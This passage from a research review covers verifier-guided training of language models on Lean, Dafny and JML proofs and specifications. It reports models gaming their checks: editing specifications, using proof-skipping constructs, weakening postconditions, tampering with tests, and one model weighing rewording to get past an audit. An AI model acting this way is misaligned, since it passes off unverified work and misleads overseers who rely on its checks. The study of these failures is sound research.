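*OProver* (David Ma, Kaijing Ma and colleagues, 2026) teaches repair more directly, by training models on examples of it. The models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, write Lean proofs over several rounds. Each prompt contains the theorem, similar proofs from a library, the last failed proof and Lean's error messages.

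After further pretraining on mathematics, code and Lean, the models go through a repeated cycle. The current model attempts theorems that it doesn't yet solve reliably. The team trains it on each revision from the successful episodes, with the failed proof and its errors as input and the next proof as the target, and adds new proofs to the library. The team then uses reinforcement learning on theorems that the model solves only some of the time.

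In that last step, a round earns 0.8 if Lean accepts the proof, plus 0.2 for correct formatting, and nothing otherwise. Compiling part of a proof earns no credit. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the team pools eight episodes of up to four rounds each and compares all the rounds with one another. A failed draft therefore scores below a successful repair that follows it, whereas a single reward for the whole episode would reinforce both.

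The team measured how much feedback helps by limiting the trained models to first-round attempts, with the library still available. The table gives pass@32 in percent.

| Benchmark | 8B, full loop | 8B, no feedback | 32B, full loop | 32B, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniF2F | 91.8 | 87.7 | 93.3 | 88.4 |
| ProverBench | 56.0 | 50.6 | 58.2 | 52.0 |
| ProofNet | 31.9 | 22.4 | 33.2 | 25.8 |
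| MathOlympiad | 21.7 | 15.8 | 22.8 | 16.5 |
| PutnamBench | 9.0 | 5.7 | 11.3 | 7.0 |

Both columns for each model use the same weights and library, with 32 samples. But a sample in the full loop is an episode of several rounds, while a sample without feedback is one proof, so the full loop made more attempts. On ProofNet, a set of undergraduate theorems, the score fell from 31.9% with the full loop to 22.4% without feedback, and part of that drop could come from making fewer attempts.

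A second experiment fixed the total number of attempts and varied the length of each repair chain. With medium and large totals, chains of sixteen rounds did best on four of the five benchmarks. On PutnamBench, the hardest, eight rounds did better than sixteen (11.3% versus 10.7% for the larger model with 256 attempts). These results are stronger evidence for repair than those in the table, but repair prompts are longer, so the same number of attempts still uses a different number of tokens.

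In Li and Li's Lean experiments, frozen models of similar size did no better with repair than with fresh attempts, which suggests that training on repairs can make a loop worthwhile. *OProver* doesn't test this directly, because it removes feedback only at inference and never trains a model without feedback.

### Credit for each proof obligation

A verifier's diagnostics allow a finer reward than pass or fail on compiling or verifying. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, reward a program for the proof obligations it meets. They train a model on two tasks. In annotation repair, the model receives correct code and a specification and writes the missing proof annotations. In code generation, it receives only the specification and writes both the code and the annotations.

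The model has up to twenty turns, in which it can run the verifier, execute the code, check that it hasn't broken the rules, or submit. The best submission counts. Before the episode begins, the training program sorts the open obligations into five categories: postconditions, preconditions, safety, invariants and termination. If category $c$ has $N_c$ obligations and the submission fails $e_c$ of them, the score is

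$$\Omega = \frac{\sum_c w_c r_c}{\sum_c w_c}, \qquad r_c = \frac{\max(0,\, N_c - e_c)}{N_c},$$

where the sums cover the categories that the task uses. In code generation, postconditions have the largest weight $w_c$. In annotation repair, invariants do. The model can't raise its score by adding easy obligations, such as the invariant `true`, because the counts are fixed in advance.

For annotation repair, Ma and colleagues also take invariants from a reference proof and hide them from the model. They insert each invariant into the model's submission as an assertion and use the verifier to check whether the model's own annotations imply it.

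The summing method shows the effect. Its postcondition has weight 0.5 and its two hidden invariants share a category with weight 1. The draft with no invariants scores 0. The second draft, which has the formula for `s` but no bound on `i`, proves one of the two hidden invariants and not the postcondition, so

$$\Omega = \frac{1 \times \tfrac{1}{2} + 0.5 \times 0}{1 + 0.5} = \frac{1}{3}.$$

A pass-or-fail reward would give both drafts 0, and Dafny gives the same error message for both, so here only the partial-credit reward shows progress.

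Ma and colleagues give a fully verified program a bonus of 2. They subtract 1 if the model changed the specification and 3 if it used a construct that skips a proof, and either offence forfeits the bonus. Cheating therefore always scores below an honest partial proof. Before training, the models broke these rules in 10% to 45% of DafnyBench submissions, depending on model size. After training, the rate for the largest model fell to nearly zero. In one episode, the model worked out that no program could meet the specification and added an assumption to make the proof pass. The verifier accepted the file but the audit rejected it, and the model then considered whether different wording would get past the audit.

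The next table compares ways of training the largest model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, with the percentage of held-out DafnyBench tasks that it verified.

| Training signal | Annotation repair | Code generation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4 | 66.1 |
| Imitating reference solutions | 60.9 | 53.2 |
| Pass or fail | 75.2 | 71.0 |
| Credit for obligations | 76.7 | 93.5 |

Training with the finer reward solved 28 more of the 124 code-generation tasks than training with a pass-or-fail reward, but only 2 more of the 129 repair tasks. Ma and colleagues attribute the larger gap on code generation to groups in which every attempt fails. That explanation is incomplete, because the untrained model started at about the same rate on both tasks. They report results from the checkpoint that did best on the held-out tasks, which inflates the scores of every trained model in the table.

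Ma and colleagues trained a copy of the model on annotation repair, froze it, and used it to rewrite the annotations in each code-generation submission. The code-generation rate was 93.5% with this helper and 88.7% without it. Training on Dafny also helped in another language, raising the model's code-generation rate on a set of Verus tasks from 17.2% to 36.6%.

The gains were larger on SWE-Proof, which describes the behaviour needed to fix real issues in Python projects and uses the verifier Nagini. Annotation repair rose from 3.1% to 68.8% and code generation from 56.3% to 100%. These rates don't fit the stated test sets of 58 and 109 tasks, but they are all multiples of 1/32, so they may come from only 32 tasks.

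### Better first drafts or better repairs

A trained model could verify more programs because it repairs its mistakes better or because it makes fewer of them. Ma and colleagues compared held-out episodes from the first and last quarters of training. The table gives the percentages for the first quarter, then the last. Its last column covers only episodes whose first submission failed.

| Training run | First submission verified | Verified after a failed first submission |
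|---|---|---|
| DafnyBench, code generation | 52.8 → 66.9 | 38.2 → 53.7 |
| DafnyBench, annotation repair | 46.8 → 42.9 | 42.9 → 47.2 |
| SWE-Proof, code generation | 58.7 → 82.5 | 27.6 → 89.3 |
| SWE-Proof, annotation repair | 0.7 → 19.4 | 9.1 → 48.8 |

First submissions and recovery both improved in three of the four runs. Combining the columns shows that overall success on DafnyBench code generation rose from about 71% to 85%, with better first submissions and better recovery contributing about equally. On SWE-Proof annotation repair, success rose from about 10% to 59%, mostly through better recovery. It would have reached 49% if only recovery had improved, and 27% if only first submissions had.

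In DafnyBench annotation repair, the two changes cancel out, so success stays at about 70% in both periods. The reported 9.3-point gain on this task is the difference between the untrained model and the best checkpoint.

In SWE-Proof annotation repair, recovery from failed first submissions rose fivefold during training. Resubmitting more often explains little of that rise, since the model already submitted again after 85% of failed first submissions early in training, compared with 99% late in training. But the model can run the verifier before it submits anything, so a "first submission" may already be a repaired draft. Ma and colleagues also didn't test the trained model with the diagnostics hidden, so some of the recovery may come from extra tries rather than from using the diagnostics.

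These results look very different from Tan's, where the model repaired about 1% of its failures. Ma and colleagues started with a stronger model, allowed five times as many turns, didn't penalise success on later turns and rewarded partial progress on the proof. No experiment tests these differences separately.

### Full reward for the wrong program

A verifier's reward is only as good as the specification. Tan found this in the first training run, which used a 7-billion-parameter model and 618 programming tasks translated into Dafny. The model made eight separate attempts each time a task came up and could not revise them. The average reward on held-out tasks rose from 0.022 to a peak of 0.581, which means at least 53% of the programs verified at the peak, even if every failed program earned credit for compiling.

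Many of those programs were probably not what the tasks asked for. In a task called Cowbell Packing, the only postcondition was that the result is at least 0. The model's program was `result := 0`, which verifies and earned the full reward. In another task, about the area left on a farm, the specification defined a function that computes $ab - a - b + 1$ and required the result to equal its output. The model called that function instead of working out the formula, so its program is correct, but the model is rewarded without learning to solve the problem.

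Tan found these cases among five held-out tasks whose outputs the training program had logged, so their overall frequency is unknown. Tan then had Claude Opus 4.5 rate all 2,334 Dafny tasks in the full benchmark for difficulty, how faithful the specification was and how much of the answer it revealed. Only 1,149 tasks passed, including 196 of the 677 from the source used for the first run, which gives some indication of how common such cases are.

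Training on the filtered tasks was much harder. With the same reward scheme, the average reward peaked at 0.247, then fell to 0.097. Removing easy rewards leaves more groups in which every attempt fails, so a more faithful reward can also be a weaker training signal.

The audit in Ma and colleagues' system checks that the model returns the given specification unchanged. It wouldn't catch the cowbell program, which leaves the specification as given. Their reward guards against the model changing the specification but doesn't test whether the specification was correct in the first place.

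### When the model outgrows its checker

Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026), in *The Verification Horizon*, argues that no fixed reward keeps working as a model improves. Every checker measures a stand-in for what the user wants, such as whether the code passes a set of tests. A stronger model is better at finding solutions that pass the check without doing what the user wants, and training reinforces those solutions. The reward can also stop being useful because nearly every attempt passes. The team concludes that developers have to keep improving the checker as the model improves.

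The main experiment trained a Qwen model to fix issues in software projects, with the projects' tests as the reward. Some attempts passed by looking up the original fix online or in the project's history, or by tampering with the tests. The team built a monitor that searches the record of each attempt for such shortcuts and lowers the reward when it finds one. During training, another agent looked for new shortcuts in recent attempts, and the team added these shortcuts to the list the monitor checks for.

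The table shows the average percentage of tasks on three versions of the SWE-bench benchmark.

| Outcome | Trained without the monitor | Trained with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests | 68.8 | 61.1 |
| Passed with no flagged shortcut | 40.2 | 60.5 |
| Passed with a flagged shortcut | 28.6 | 0.6 |

The model trained without the monitor scores almost 8 points higher on the tests alone. However, late in its training, the share of clean solutions fell sharply while the pass rate stayed high.

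The monitor's list defines which solutions count as clean, so a solution that uses an unlisted shortcut still counts as clean and makes the trained model look better. The team compared an updated monitor with no monitor, but not with a fixed one, so the experiment supports monitoring but doesn't show how much the updates mattered.

The checkers in these experiments were tests, other models and users, not proof checkers. A proof checker is much harder to fool about whether a program meets its specification. But the specification only approximates the intended behavior, and Tan's 7-billion-parameter model was already strong enough to exploit weak specifications. Even with a sound checker, training can stop helping once a model produces verified code for nearly every task, as Ma and colleagues' model did in SWE-Proof code generation. The attempts in a group then get almost the same reward, so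 further training needs harder tasks or stronger specifications.

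## What a passing check leaves unproved

A verifier checks that a program agrees with its specification. The English request isn't part of its input, so it can't detect that the specification misstates the request. When a person supplies the specification, a loop can protect it with a text check like AxDafny's. When the model writes both the code and the specification, it can get rid of an error message by weakening the specification instead of proving the original one.

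Suppose that the request is to return the largest number in a non-empty list. A faithful specification needs two conditions, which we can put into a predicate, a named condition that a postcondition can refer to:

```
predicate MaxCorrect(nums: seq<int>, r: int)
{
  r in nums                                        // the result is in the list
  && forall i :: 0 <= i < |nums| ==> nums[i] <= r  // nothing in the list is larger
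}
```

With only the first condition, 3 would be a correct answer for the list [5, 3, 7]. With only the second, 100 would be.

A model's first draft might combine this predicate with a correct loop that has no invariants. Dafny then reports that it could not prove the postcondition. Adding invariants removes the error, but so does replacing the two conditions with `r >= 0`. After that change, Dafny also accepts this method:

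```
method Max(nums: seq<int>) returns (r: int)
  requires |nums| > 0
  ensures MaxCorrect(nums, r)
{
  r := 0;
}
```

For [5, 3, 7] the method returns 0, which satisfies the weakened postcondition. Under the same specification, Dafny would reject a correct maximum method, because the largest number in [−4, −2] is −2, which violates `r >= 0`.

The maximum task comes from *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026). The researchers found the same fault in a component of an early version of their pipeline. *TrustedCode* (2026), which tests models on the verifier Why3, also reports that a model fell back on the simplest specification when it couldn't prove a complex postcondition.

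Even specifications written for benchmarks can be too weak. Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) report in *claimcheck* that the team behind the vericoding benchmark read through its specifications and judged roughly 10% too weak and about another sixth bad translations of the task. Xie and colleagues, who had a coding agent write most of their benchmark's specifications under human review, found 60 incomplete postconditions by testing them on wrong outputs. One task asks for the first and last positions of a value in a sorted list, or −1 twice if the value is missing. Its postcondition accepted the positions −9 and −8.

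### Accepted, tied to a requirement, true to the request

Vempaty and colleagues argue that a single "verified" percentage mixes up three questions:

1. Does the verifier accept the program?
2. Does the proof refer to a stated requirement?
3. Does that requirement capture what the person asked for?

They answer the second question with a quick text check for pipelines that keep the specification and the code in separate files. The check looks at a method's postconditions $E_1, \dots, E_n$ and the predicates and functions that the specification file $S$ defines. The method passes if

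$$n \ge 1 \;\wedge\; \exists i,\ \exists p \in \text{Preds}(S) : p \in \text{Ids}(E_i),$$

where $\text{Ids}(E_i)$ is the set of names that appear in $E_i$. In words, the method must have a postcondition, and at least one postcondition must mention something that the specification file defines. The check takes less than 10 milliseconds per component and doesn't call the solver.

The maximum task shows what this check can and can't detect.

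| Postcondition of `Max` | Passes the reference check | Rules out `r := 0` |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| `r >= 0`, written out | No | No |
| `MaxCorrect`, defined as `r >= 0` | Yes | No |
| `MaxCorrect`, with both conditions | Yes | Yes |
| Both conditions, written out | No | Yes |

The third row passes although the predicate is nearly empty. The last row fails although the specification is complete, because the postcondition states the conditions directly instead of using a name from the specification file. Vempaty and colleagues therefore warn that a missing reference does not prove a specification is empty.

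Vempaty and colleagues applied the check to their reproduction of a 2025 pipeline by Li, Zetzsche and Somayyajula, which has a model write Dafny and then translates the result into Python. They used Claude Opus 4.7 and drew ten samples per problem. The table's two postcondition columns show percentages of accepted samples, and its other percentages are of all samples.

| Benchmark | Samples | Accepted by Dafny (%) | Any postcondition (%) | Passes the reference check (%) | Passes ordinary tests (%) |
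|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 1,640 | 99.1 | 5.3 | 1.9 | 92.6 |
| LeetCodeDataset | 2,280 | 97.2 | 9.6 | 2.7 | 63.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | 10,550 | 92.2 | 10.6 | 2.3 | 55.2 |

On HumanEval, 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition. For these, Dafny proved that loops end and that operations such as array access are safe, but it proved nothing about the result. Most of the HumanEval programs still passed the tests. On LiveCodeBench, about 40% of the programs that Dafny accepted failed the tests or could not be run on them.

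The example in the pipeline's prompt has no postcondition. It lists expected results in `expect` statements, which Dafny assumes when it verifies the file and checks only when the program runs. The model copied that form; it did not weaken its claim to get past the verifier. The 1.9% therefore shows how little an acceptance rate can mean, but it doesn't measure how often a model that tries to write a full specification ends up with an empty one. All the main results also come from one model.

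Asking for more postconditions might not produce better programs. Samples with a postcondition passed the tests less often than samples without one, by 14.0 points on HumanEval, 6.5 on LeetCodeDataset and 9.4 on LiveCodeBench. Vempaty and colleagues do not conclude that postconditions hurt, because the model may write them more often for harder problems.

### Verified programs that fail hidden tests

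Vempaty and colleagues also studied their own pipeline, VCG, in which separate agents split the task into components, write Dafny specifications, write the code and repair the proofs. The repair loop includes the reference check, so all 18,008 verified components that VCG produced pass it. The team added the check after an internal audit in which about 27% of the components that Dafny accepted failed it, although they say that confirming this figure would require the original records.

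To answer the third question, they translated VCG's output into Rust and ran hidden tests on the samples whose components had all verified. On MBPP-Rust, which has 208 short tasks, 124 of 1,080 samples failed the tests (11.48%). On the 687 LeetCode problems in the benchmark of Xie and colleagues, 229 of 1,545 failed (14.82%).

An incomplete specification is only one possible cause of these failures. They could also come from errors in combining the components, in the translation to Rust or in the tests, or from slow code, which caused most of the test failures among AxDafny's verified programs. The two rates are thus rough estimates of how often the specification missed the request, and Vempaty and colleagues present them that way.

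A more direct test examines the specification itself. Post2Exe, a tool by Xie and colleagues, turns a postcondition into an ordinary program that can be run on right and wrong outputs. Vempaty and colleagues used it on the 1,316 LeetCode samples that had verified and passed the hidden tests. Only 535 of them (40.7%) had a specification that passed both this test and a separate check of the preconditions. Some of the other 781 specifications may be adequate, because these tools can't settle every case. Post2Exe could convert only 85% of the postconditions in the benchmark it was built for.

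Of all 6,870 attempts, 7.79% passed everything. Vempaty and colleagues compare this with the 5.51% that Xie and colleagues report for GPT-5.5 on the same problems, but the budgets and the amount of repair differ, so the comparison doesn't show that VCG is better.

### What Lean feedback adds when the model writes the statement

Neither of those pipelines was tested both with and without feedback, so they can't show whether a loop widens the gap between passing the check and having the intended meaning. Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) ran that comparison in *Beyond Compilation*, where the task is to translate a theorem from English into Lean without proving it. Lean can check that the translation is well formed, but not that it means the same thing as the English.

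The test set contains 227 statements from four open textbooks on algebra, topology, real analysis and complex analysis. An agent built on GPT-5.2 could have up to three kinds of tool:

- **drafting:** a first translation by Herald, a model trained to write Lean;
- **search:** look-ups in Lean's mathematical library and on the web;
- **feedback:** Lean's response to the current translation, with error messages.

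Zhang and colleagues ran every statement under all eight combinations. The table gives the number of translations that compiled, the number judged faithful, and the number that compiled but were not judged faithful.

| Other tools | Without Lean feedback | With Lean feedback |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54 / 45 / 9 | 203 / 127 / 76 |
| Drafting | 65 / 56 / 9 | 207 / 122 / 85 |
| Search | 109 / 80 / 29 | 189 / 132 / 57 |
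| Drafting and search | 121 / 84 / 37 | 198 / 131 / 67 |

Feedback alone raised the number of faithful translations from 45 to 127, but it also raised the number that compiled without being accepted as faithful from 9 to 76. It therefore helps someone who reads every result, but someone who relies on the compiler would get a rejected translation 37% of the time instead of 17%. Averaged over the four rows, feedback raised the share of translations that compiled by 49.3 percentage points, and 22.1 of those points were translations that the judges rejected.

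The other tools mattered less once feedback was available. Adding search to feedback cut the number of rejected translations from 76 to 57. But it made 30 statements faithful and 25 others unfaithful, a net gain of only 5 faithful statements. Drafting had no measurable effect on faithfulness.

Two of the errors show how a translation can pass Lean's check and still lose the meaning of the original. In one theorem, a set of square matrices that is closed under products and inverses must contain the identity matrix. The translation left out the textbook's assumption that every matrix in the set is invertible. Lean's library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix, so the set that contains only the zero matrix meets every condition in the translation. That set doesn't contain the identity, so the Lean statement is false.

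The other theorem gives conditions for a complex function to have a logarithm. One is that the function maps every loop in its domain to a loop that can shrink to a point without crossing zero. The Lean version requires only that, for every loop in the domain, some loop can shrink to a point. A loop that stays at one point always satisfies this, so the condition excludes no functions.

The design of the loop probably contributes to such errors, because a run ends the first time Lean accepts the file. The prompt includes an instruction to check the meaning before finishing, but the program that runs the agent doesn't enforce it. With feedback, 82.9% of runs of one or two steps ended in a faithful translation, compared with 11.5% of runs of 19 to 24 steps. The extra steps may not themselves cause the loss of meaning, since hard statements take more steps and runs that hit the limit without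 compiling count as failures.

Zhang and colleagues also didn't compare the loop with fresh attempts. The agent with feedback alone called Lean 899 times, about four times per statement. If every statement had the same chance of compiling, four fresh attempts would give at least one compiling translation for 66% of statements. If 83% of those were faithful, as in the single attempts, 55% of all statements would have a faithful translation, about the same as the loop's 56%. Another 11% would have a translation that compiled but was unfaithful, compared with the loop's 33%. Fresh attempts would do worse than this because real statements differ in difficulty, but the loop's gain in faithful translations could still come largely from having more tries.

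### How people checked the judges

These statements have no reference translations, so GPT-5.2 and Gemini-2.5-Pro graded each translation from 0 to 10. A translation counted as faithful if it compiled and both grades were at least 9. Zhang and colleagues then compared this rule with human judgement in three ways.

| Translations checked | Reviewers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 70 that both judges accepted | One | 67 faithful |
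| All 67 that compiled and the judges rejected, from the agent with all tools | Three | 54 unfaithful |
| 59 by Aristotle, a system made by the company Harmonic | Three | Same verdict as the judges on 54 |

The judges rarely accepted a bad translation but rejected some good ones, so the counts of unfaithful translations above are somewhat too high. If the judges made mistakes at the same rate for the agent with feedback alone, about 61 of its 76 rejected translations were wrong. A separate review of the 9 rejected single attempts found that 7 were wrong. On these estimates, feedback would still have increased the number of wrong translations that compile almost ninefold.

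Human reviewers also disagree and make mistakes. Pairs of reviewers gave the same verdict on Aristotle's translations only 76% to 91% of the time. Two of the three reviewers are co-authors of the study. Zhang and colleagues later used Lean to show that the human majority had accepted at least three unfaithful translations.

### Newer models without the loop

In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues gave the same task to two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, with one attempt per statement and no tools. GPT-5.2 was the only judge this time. It accepted 83% of the statements for each model, compared with 21% for GPT-5.2's single attempts and 59% for the GPT-5.2 agent that ran the whole loop with all three tools.

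These results leave little room for Lean's error messages to help. GPT-6 Astra's translations compiled for 214 of the 227 statements and Opus 5.5's for 218, so feedback could fix the translations of at most 13 and 9 statements, compared with about 150 for GPT-5.2. A loop that stops when Lean accepts the file would not correct the other errors, which are in translations that already compile.

All four textbooks are public, so the newer models may have seen them in training, and Zhang and colleagues didn't run those models with tools. The result also covers only translating short statements. A loop can still matter a great deal when the model has to find a proof, as it did for Opus 5.5 in the equivalence proofs of Wang, Miltner and Chen.

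Most of the newer models' rejected translations were probably right. Opus 5.5, with access to Lean, reviewed all 54 translations that compiled but that GPT-5.2 had rejected, and GPT-6.1 Sol then reviewed them too. They found 4 real errors. They attributed 32 of the other rejections to mistakes by GPT-5.2, 11 to faulty textbook statements, and 7 to both. On human-labelled cases the same review missed about one error in six, and Opus 5.5 was partly reviewing its own work. Some evidence doesn't depend on any reviewer. Lean proved nine pairs of translations equivalent although GPT-5.2 had accepted one of each pair and rejected the other. In one pair the texts were identical, and GPT-5.2 graded them 10 and 2.

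A fixed judge becomes less useful as the translations improve. Let $e$ be the share of compiling translations that are unfaithful, $m$ the share of those that the judge wrongly accepts, and $f$ the share of faithful ones that it wrongly rejects. Then the share of rejections that are real errors is

$$\frac{e(1-m)}{e(1-m) + (1-e)f}.$$

With $m = f = 0.1$, 79% of the judge's rejections are real errors if 30% of the translations are wrong, but only 8% are real errors if 1% are wrong. In the second case, a loop that sent the rejections back for repair would mostly ask the model to change translations that were already right.

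### Specifications for programs

Stronger models have not closed the gap as clearly for programs, although none of the studies below includes GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) had models write ACSL specifications for C code. GPT-5.5 wrote many more specifications that the verifier Frama-C could process than GPT-5.4-mini or DeepSeek-V4-Pro did, but its share of correct ones was only slightly higher. People examined 50 specifications from each model and found 15 of GPT-5.5's correct and 14 of GPT-5.4-mini's.

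The feedback an agent receives can favour specifications that are too weak. In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) asked agents to write Verus specifications for 581 competition problems. The agents could test a draft as often as they liked on three examples, all of them valid inputs or correct outputs, so a specification that accepts everything would pass.

The hidden tests also included invalid inputs and wrong outputs. GPT-5.3-Codex's specifications accepted every valid case on 76.6% of problems, but they both accepted every valid case and rejected every bad one on only 57.8%. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 82.4% and 77.8%. Misunderstanding the problems is unlikely to explain the difference. The researchers also had GPT-5.3-Codex write ordinary Python for 187 of the problems where its specification was wrong, and it solved 153.

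In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) tested whether writing a specification helps with real software. They had Claude Opus 4.8 try to fix 500 reported issues in Python projects and used hidden tests to check whether each fix worked. The verifier results in the table are averages over Nagini, which checks Python, and two verifiers based on Lean.

| What the agent had | Issues fixed (%) |
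|---|---|
| The issue and the project only | 85.0 |
| A verifier, and instructions to write its own specification | 84.8 |
| The files and functions to change | 88.2 |
| A verifier and a correct specification | 95.1 |

The agent did better when it was given a correct specification, but not when it wrote and verified its own. Part of that gain comes from information about the answer, because Ma and colleagues built the correct specifications with access to the official fix and the hidden tests. They screened the specifications for leaks, but a specification still describes exactly what the agent should aim for. With a version in structured English and no proof, the agent fixed 97.8% of issues, slightly more than with the formal versions.

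The formal specifications had an advantage when Ma and colleagues checked fixes beyond the hidden tests. A model searched for inputs on which the unaided agent's fixes behaved differently from the official ones, and found them for 134 of the 425 fixes that had passed the tests. With the English specification, the same kind of search lowered the share counted as fixed from 97.8% to 80.0%. With the formal specifications, requiring a proof lowered it by less than one percentage point.

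To see why the agent's own specifications didn't help, Ma and colleagues had it write specifications without fixing the issue, and three model auditors tried to find flaws in each one. On average 56% passed. The postconditions were rarely too weak for the functions they covered, since only 3.9% let a faulty version verify. The most common fault, in 42.5% of cases, was leaving out functions whose behaviour had to change. A real fix often touches several functions, and a proof about one doesn't constrain the others.

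Ma and colleagues also audited the specifications from the runs in which the agent tried to fix issues. The specification failed the audit in 92.3% of the runs where the fix failed and 50.5% of those where it worked. The verifier rejected few of these faulty specifications. When Ma and colleagues required an accepted proof as well as passing tests, the success rate was 84.7%, almost the same as with tests alone.

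## Feedback on whether a specification is strong enough

A rule of Hoare's logic explains why a model can silence the verifier by weakening its own specification. Write $\{P\}\,C\,\{Q\}$ for the claim that code $C$ meets precondition $P$ and postcondition $Q$. The rule is

$$\{P\}\,C\,\{Q\}, \quad P' \Rightarrow P, \quad Q \Rightarrow Q' \quad \text{together imply} \quad \{P'\}\,C\,\{Q'\}.$$

Code that meets a specification also meets every version with a stronger precondition or a weaker postcondition. Both changes make the proof easier and the specification less useful, and the verifier reports no error for either. A loop meant to produce strong specifications needs another source of feedback, such as examples of right and wrong behaviour or a comparison with the English request.

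### Four faults and one pass rate

Preconditions and postconditions can each be too strong or too weak. The table shows each of these four faults in a specification of the maximum task. The correct specification requires a non-empty list and a result that is its largest element.

| Fault | Change to the specification | Effect | Can correct code still verify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precondition too strong | The first element must be at least 0 | Excludes the valid list [−4, −2] | Yes |
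| Precondition too weak | The list may be empty | Admits an input that has no maximum | No |
| Postcondition too strong | The result must also be at least 0 | Rejects −2, the maximum of [−4, −2] | No |
| Postcondition too weak | The result only has to be in the list | Accepts 3 for [5, 3, 7] | Yes |

An agent can't learn from a single pass rate which clause to change, or whether to tighten or relax it. *Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. The Java method `changeCase` swaps the case of a letter and returns any other character unchanged. A model wrote a specification for this method in the Java Modeling Language (JML), and the verifier OpenJML accepted the specification. The precondition allows only characters from `A` to `z` in the character table, which excludes valid inputs such as `+` and `~`. The postcondition covers only lowercase inputs and requires only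 that the result is some uppercase letter, so it would accept `Q` for `b`. The agent has to relax the precondition and tighten the postcondition.

The completeness rate, an older measure from the FormalBench benchmark, is the fraction of altered versions of the code that fail verification, where each version contains a small faulty change. With 33 altered versions of `changeCase`, the model's specification scores 0.36, an empty one 0.09 and an exact one 0.94. The rate ranks the three sensibly, but it gives an agent little guidance. Removing the bad precondition raises the model's score only to 0.39, and that gain comes from a version in which OpenJML could not prove an unrelated range check. The rate also can't reach 1, because two of the altered versions behave the same as the original.

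### Four scores from right and altered executions

Spec-Harness gives each fault its own score. It starts from valid executions, which are pairs of an input $i$ and the output $o$ that a reference program returns. It changes each output in up to five ways, such as adding 1 to a number, to get wrong outputs $o'$. It treats inputs as invalid if the reference program crashes or times out on them. The scores below use $\psi$ for the precondition and $\varphi$ for the postcondition.

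| Score | Share of | That satisfy | A low score means |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreCorr | Valid inputs | $\psi(i)$ | Precondition too strong |
| PreComp | Invalid inputs | $\neg\psi(i)$ | Precondition too weak |
| PostCorr | Valid executions | $\psi(i) \Rightarrow \varphi(i, o)$ | Postcondition too strong |
| PostComp | Altered executions | $\psi(i) \wedge \neg\varphi(i, o')$ | Postcondition too weak, or input excluded |

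For each check, Spec-Harness replaces the method's body with a stub that fixes the input and output. OpenJML tries to prove the condition and its negation in parallel. The check counts only if one of the proofs succeeds, so a solver timeout doesn't lower the score.

We can test the draft specification of `changeCase` on five inputs, `b`, `Q`, `+`, `~` and `7`. For each input, the wrong outputs are the four characters one or two places from the right one in ASCII. The draft's precondition allows two of the five inputs. Its postcondition rejects one of the 20 wrong outputs, `@` for the input `b`. PreComp does not apply, because the method never fails.

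| Specification | PreCorr | PostCorr | PostComp |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's draft | 0.4 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Precondition removed | 1 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Exact postcondition, old precondition | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Both repairs | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each repair changes the score for its own clause, so an agent that has made only one of the two repairs can tell from the scores that the other is missing.

Misu and colleagues scored 14,936 specifications that OpenJML had accepted, most from language models and the rest from two older tools. Of these specifications, 22.7% had no postcondition, and more than half of that group had no JML at all. Houdini, one of the older tools, uses feedback from a verifier alone. It fills in templates to propose many clauses, then deletes those that the verifier refutes. The verifier never refutes a precondition, so contradictory ones pile up. Houdini had the highest acceptance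 rate, 94% on a set of 120 methods called SpecGenBench, but only 2% of its specifications there reached 0.75 on both postcondition scores.

The scores are a rough guide to quality. Two doctoral students rated 100 of the specifications, and the 0.75 threshold matched their judgement of adequacy on 67. The older completeness rate was defined for 55 specifications, and on those it correlated better with the students' completeness ratings than PostComp did (0.72 against 0.45). But the older rate is a weak guide to repair, because only 27% of its fault detections came from a postcondition that ruled out the faulty behaviour. Most of the others were timeouts or unrelated verification failures.

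### Giving the scores to coding agents

To test the scores as feedback, Misu and colleagues ran three agents on SpecGenBench and on 120 methods from FormalBench. Claude Code used Sonnet 4.6, while Codex and VeriAct, an agent they built for the purpose, used GPT-6.1-Sol. Every agent had ten tool calls per task and could run OpenJML. In one condition, the agents could also run Spec-Harness and aimed to reach 0.75 on both postcondition scores. Final scoring used tests that no agent had seen, and a specification counted as adequate only if it also verified. The table gives percentages of tasks, first without the scores and then with them.

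| Benchmark | Agent | Adequate | Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpecGenBench | Claude Code | 52 → 62 | 86 → 74 |
| SpecGenBench | Codex | 60 → 75 | 88 → 88 |
| SpecGenBench | VeriAct | 57 → 63 | 90 → 88 |
| FormalBench | Claude Code | 23 → 28 | 68 → 45 |
| FormalBench | Codex | 25 → 41 | 74 → 69 |
| FormalBench | VeriAct | 25 → 28 | 87 → 68 |

The gains were statistically significant for Codex on both benchmarks and for Claude Code on SpecGenBench (p ≤ 0.005), but not for the other three agent-benchmark pairs (p between 0.18 and 0.45). Verification rates mostly fell, because a stronger postcondition is harder to prove within ten tool calls. On 37 tasks, Claude Code submitted a specification that met the target scores but did not verify.

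Both conditions had the same number of tool calls, so extra attempts don't explain the gains. However, tasks took 1.4 to 2.2 times as long with the scores. The experiment doesn't show that splitting the score into four caused the gains, because no agent received a single combined score instead. Each agent also ran only once per task.

Spec-Harness can't detect bugs in the reference program. It treats that program's outputs as correct, so if they are wrong, a specification that describes the wrong behaviour gets full marks. The scores also ignore the exceptions a method throws and most of its effects on memory.

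### Running a postcondition as a program

Spec-Harness needs a proof for every check. Xie and colleagues avoid this for most of their benchmark with Post2Exe. In the Rust code it produces, a condition on every position in a list becomes a loop over the list. The postcondition of the maximum task would become something like this:

```
fn max_correct(nums: &[i32], r: i32) -> bool {
    nums.contains(&r)                     // the result is in the list
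        && nums.iter().all(|&x| x <= r)   // nothing in the list is larger
}
```

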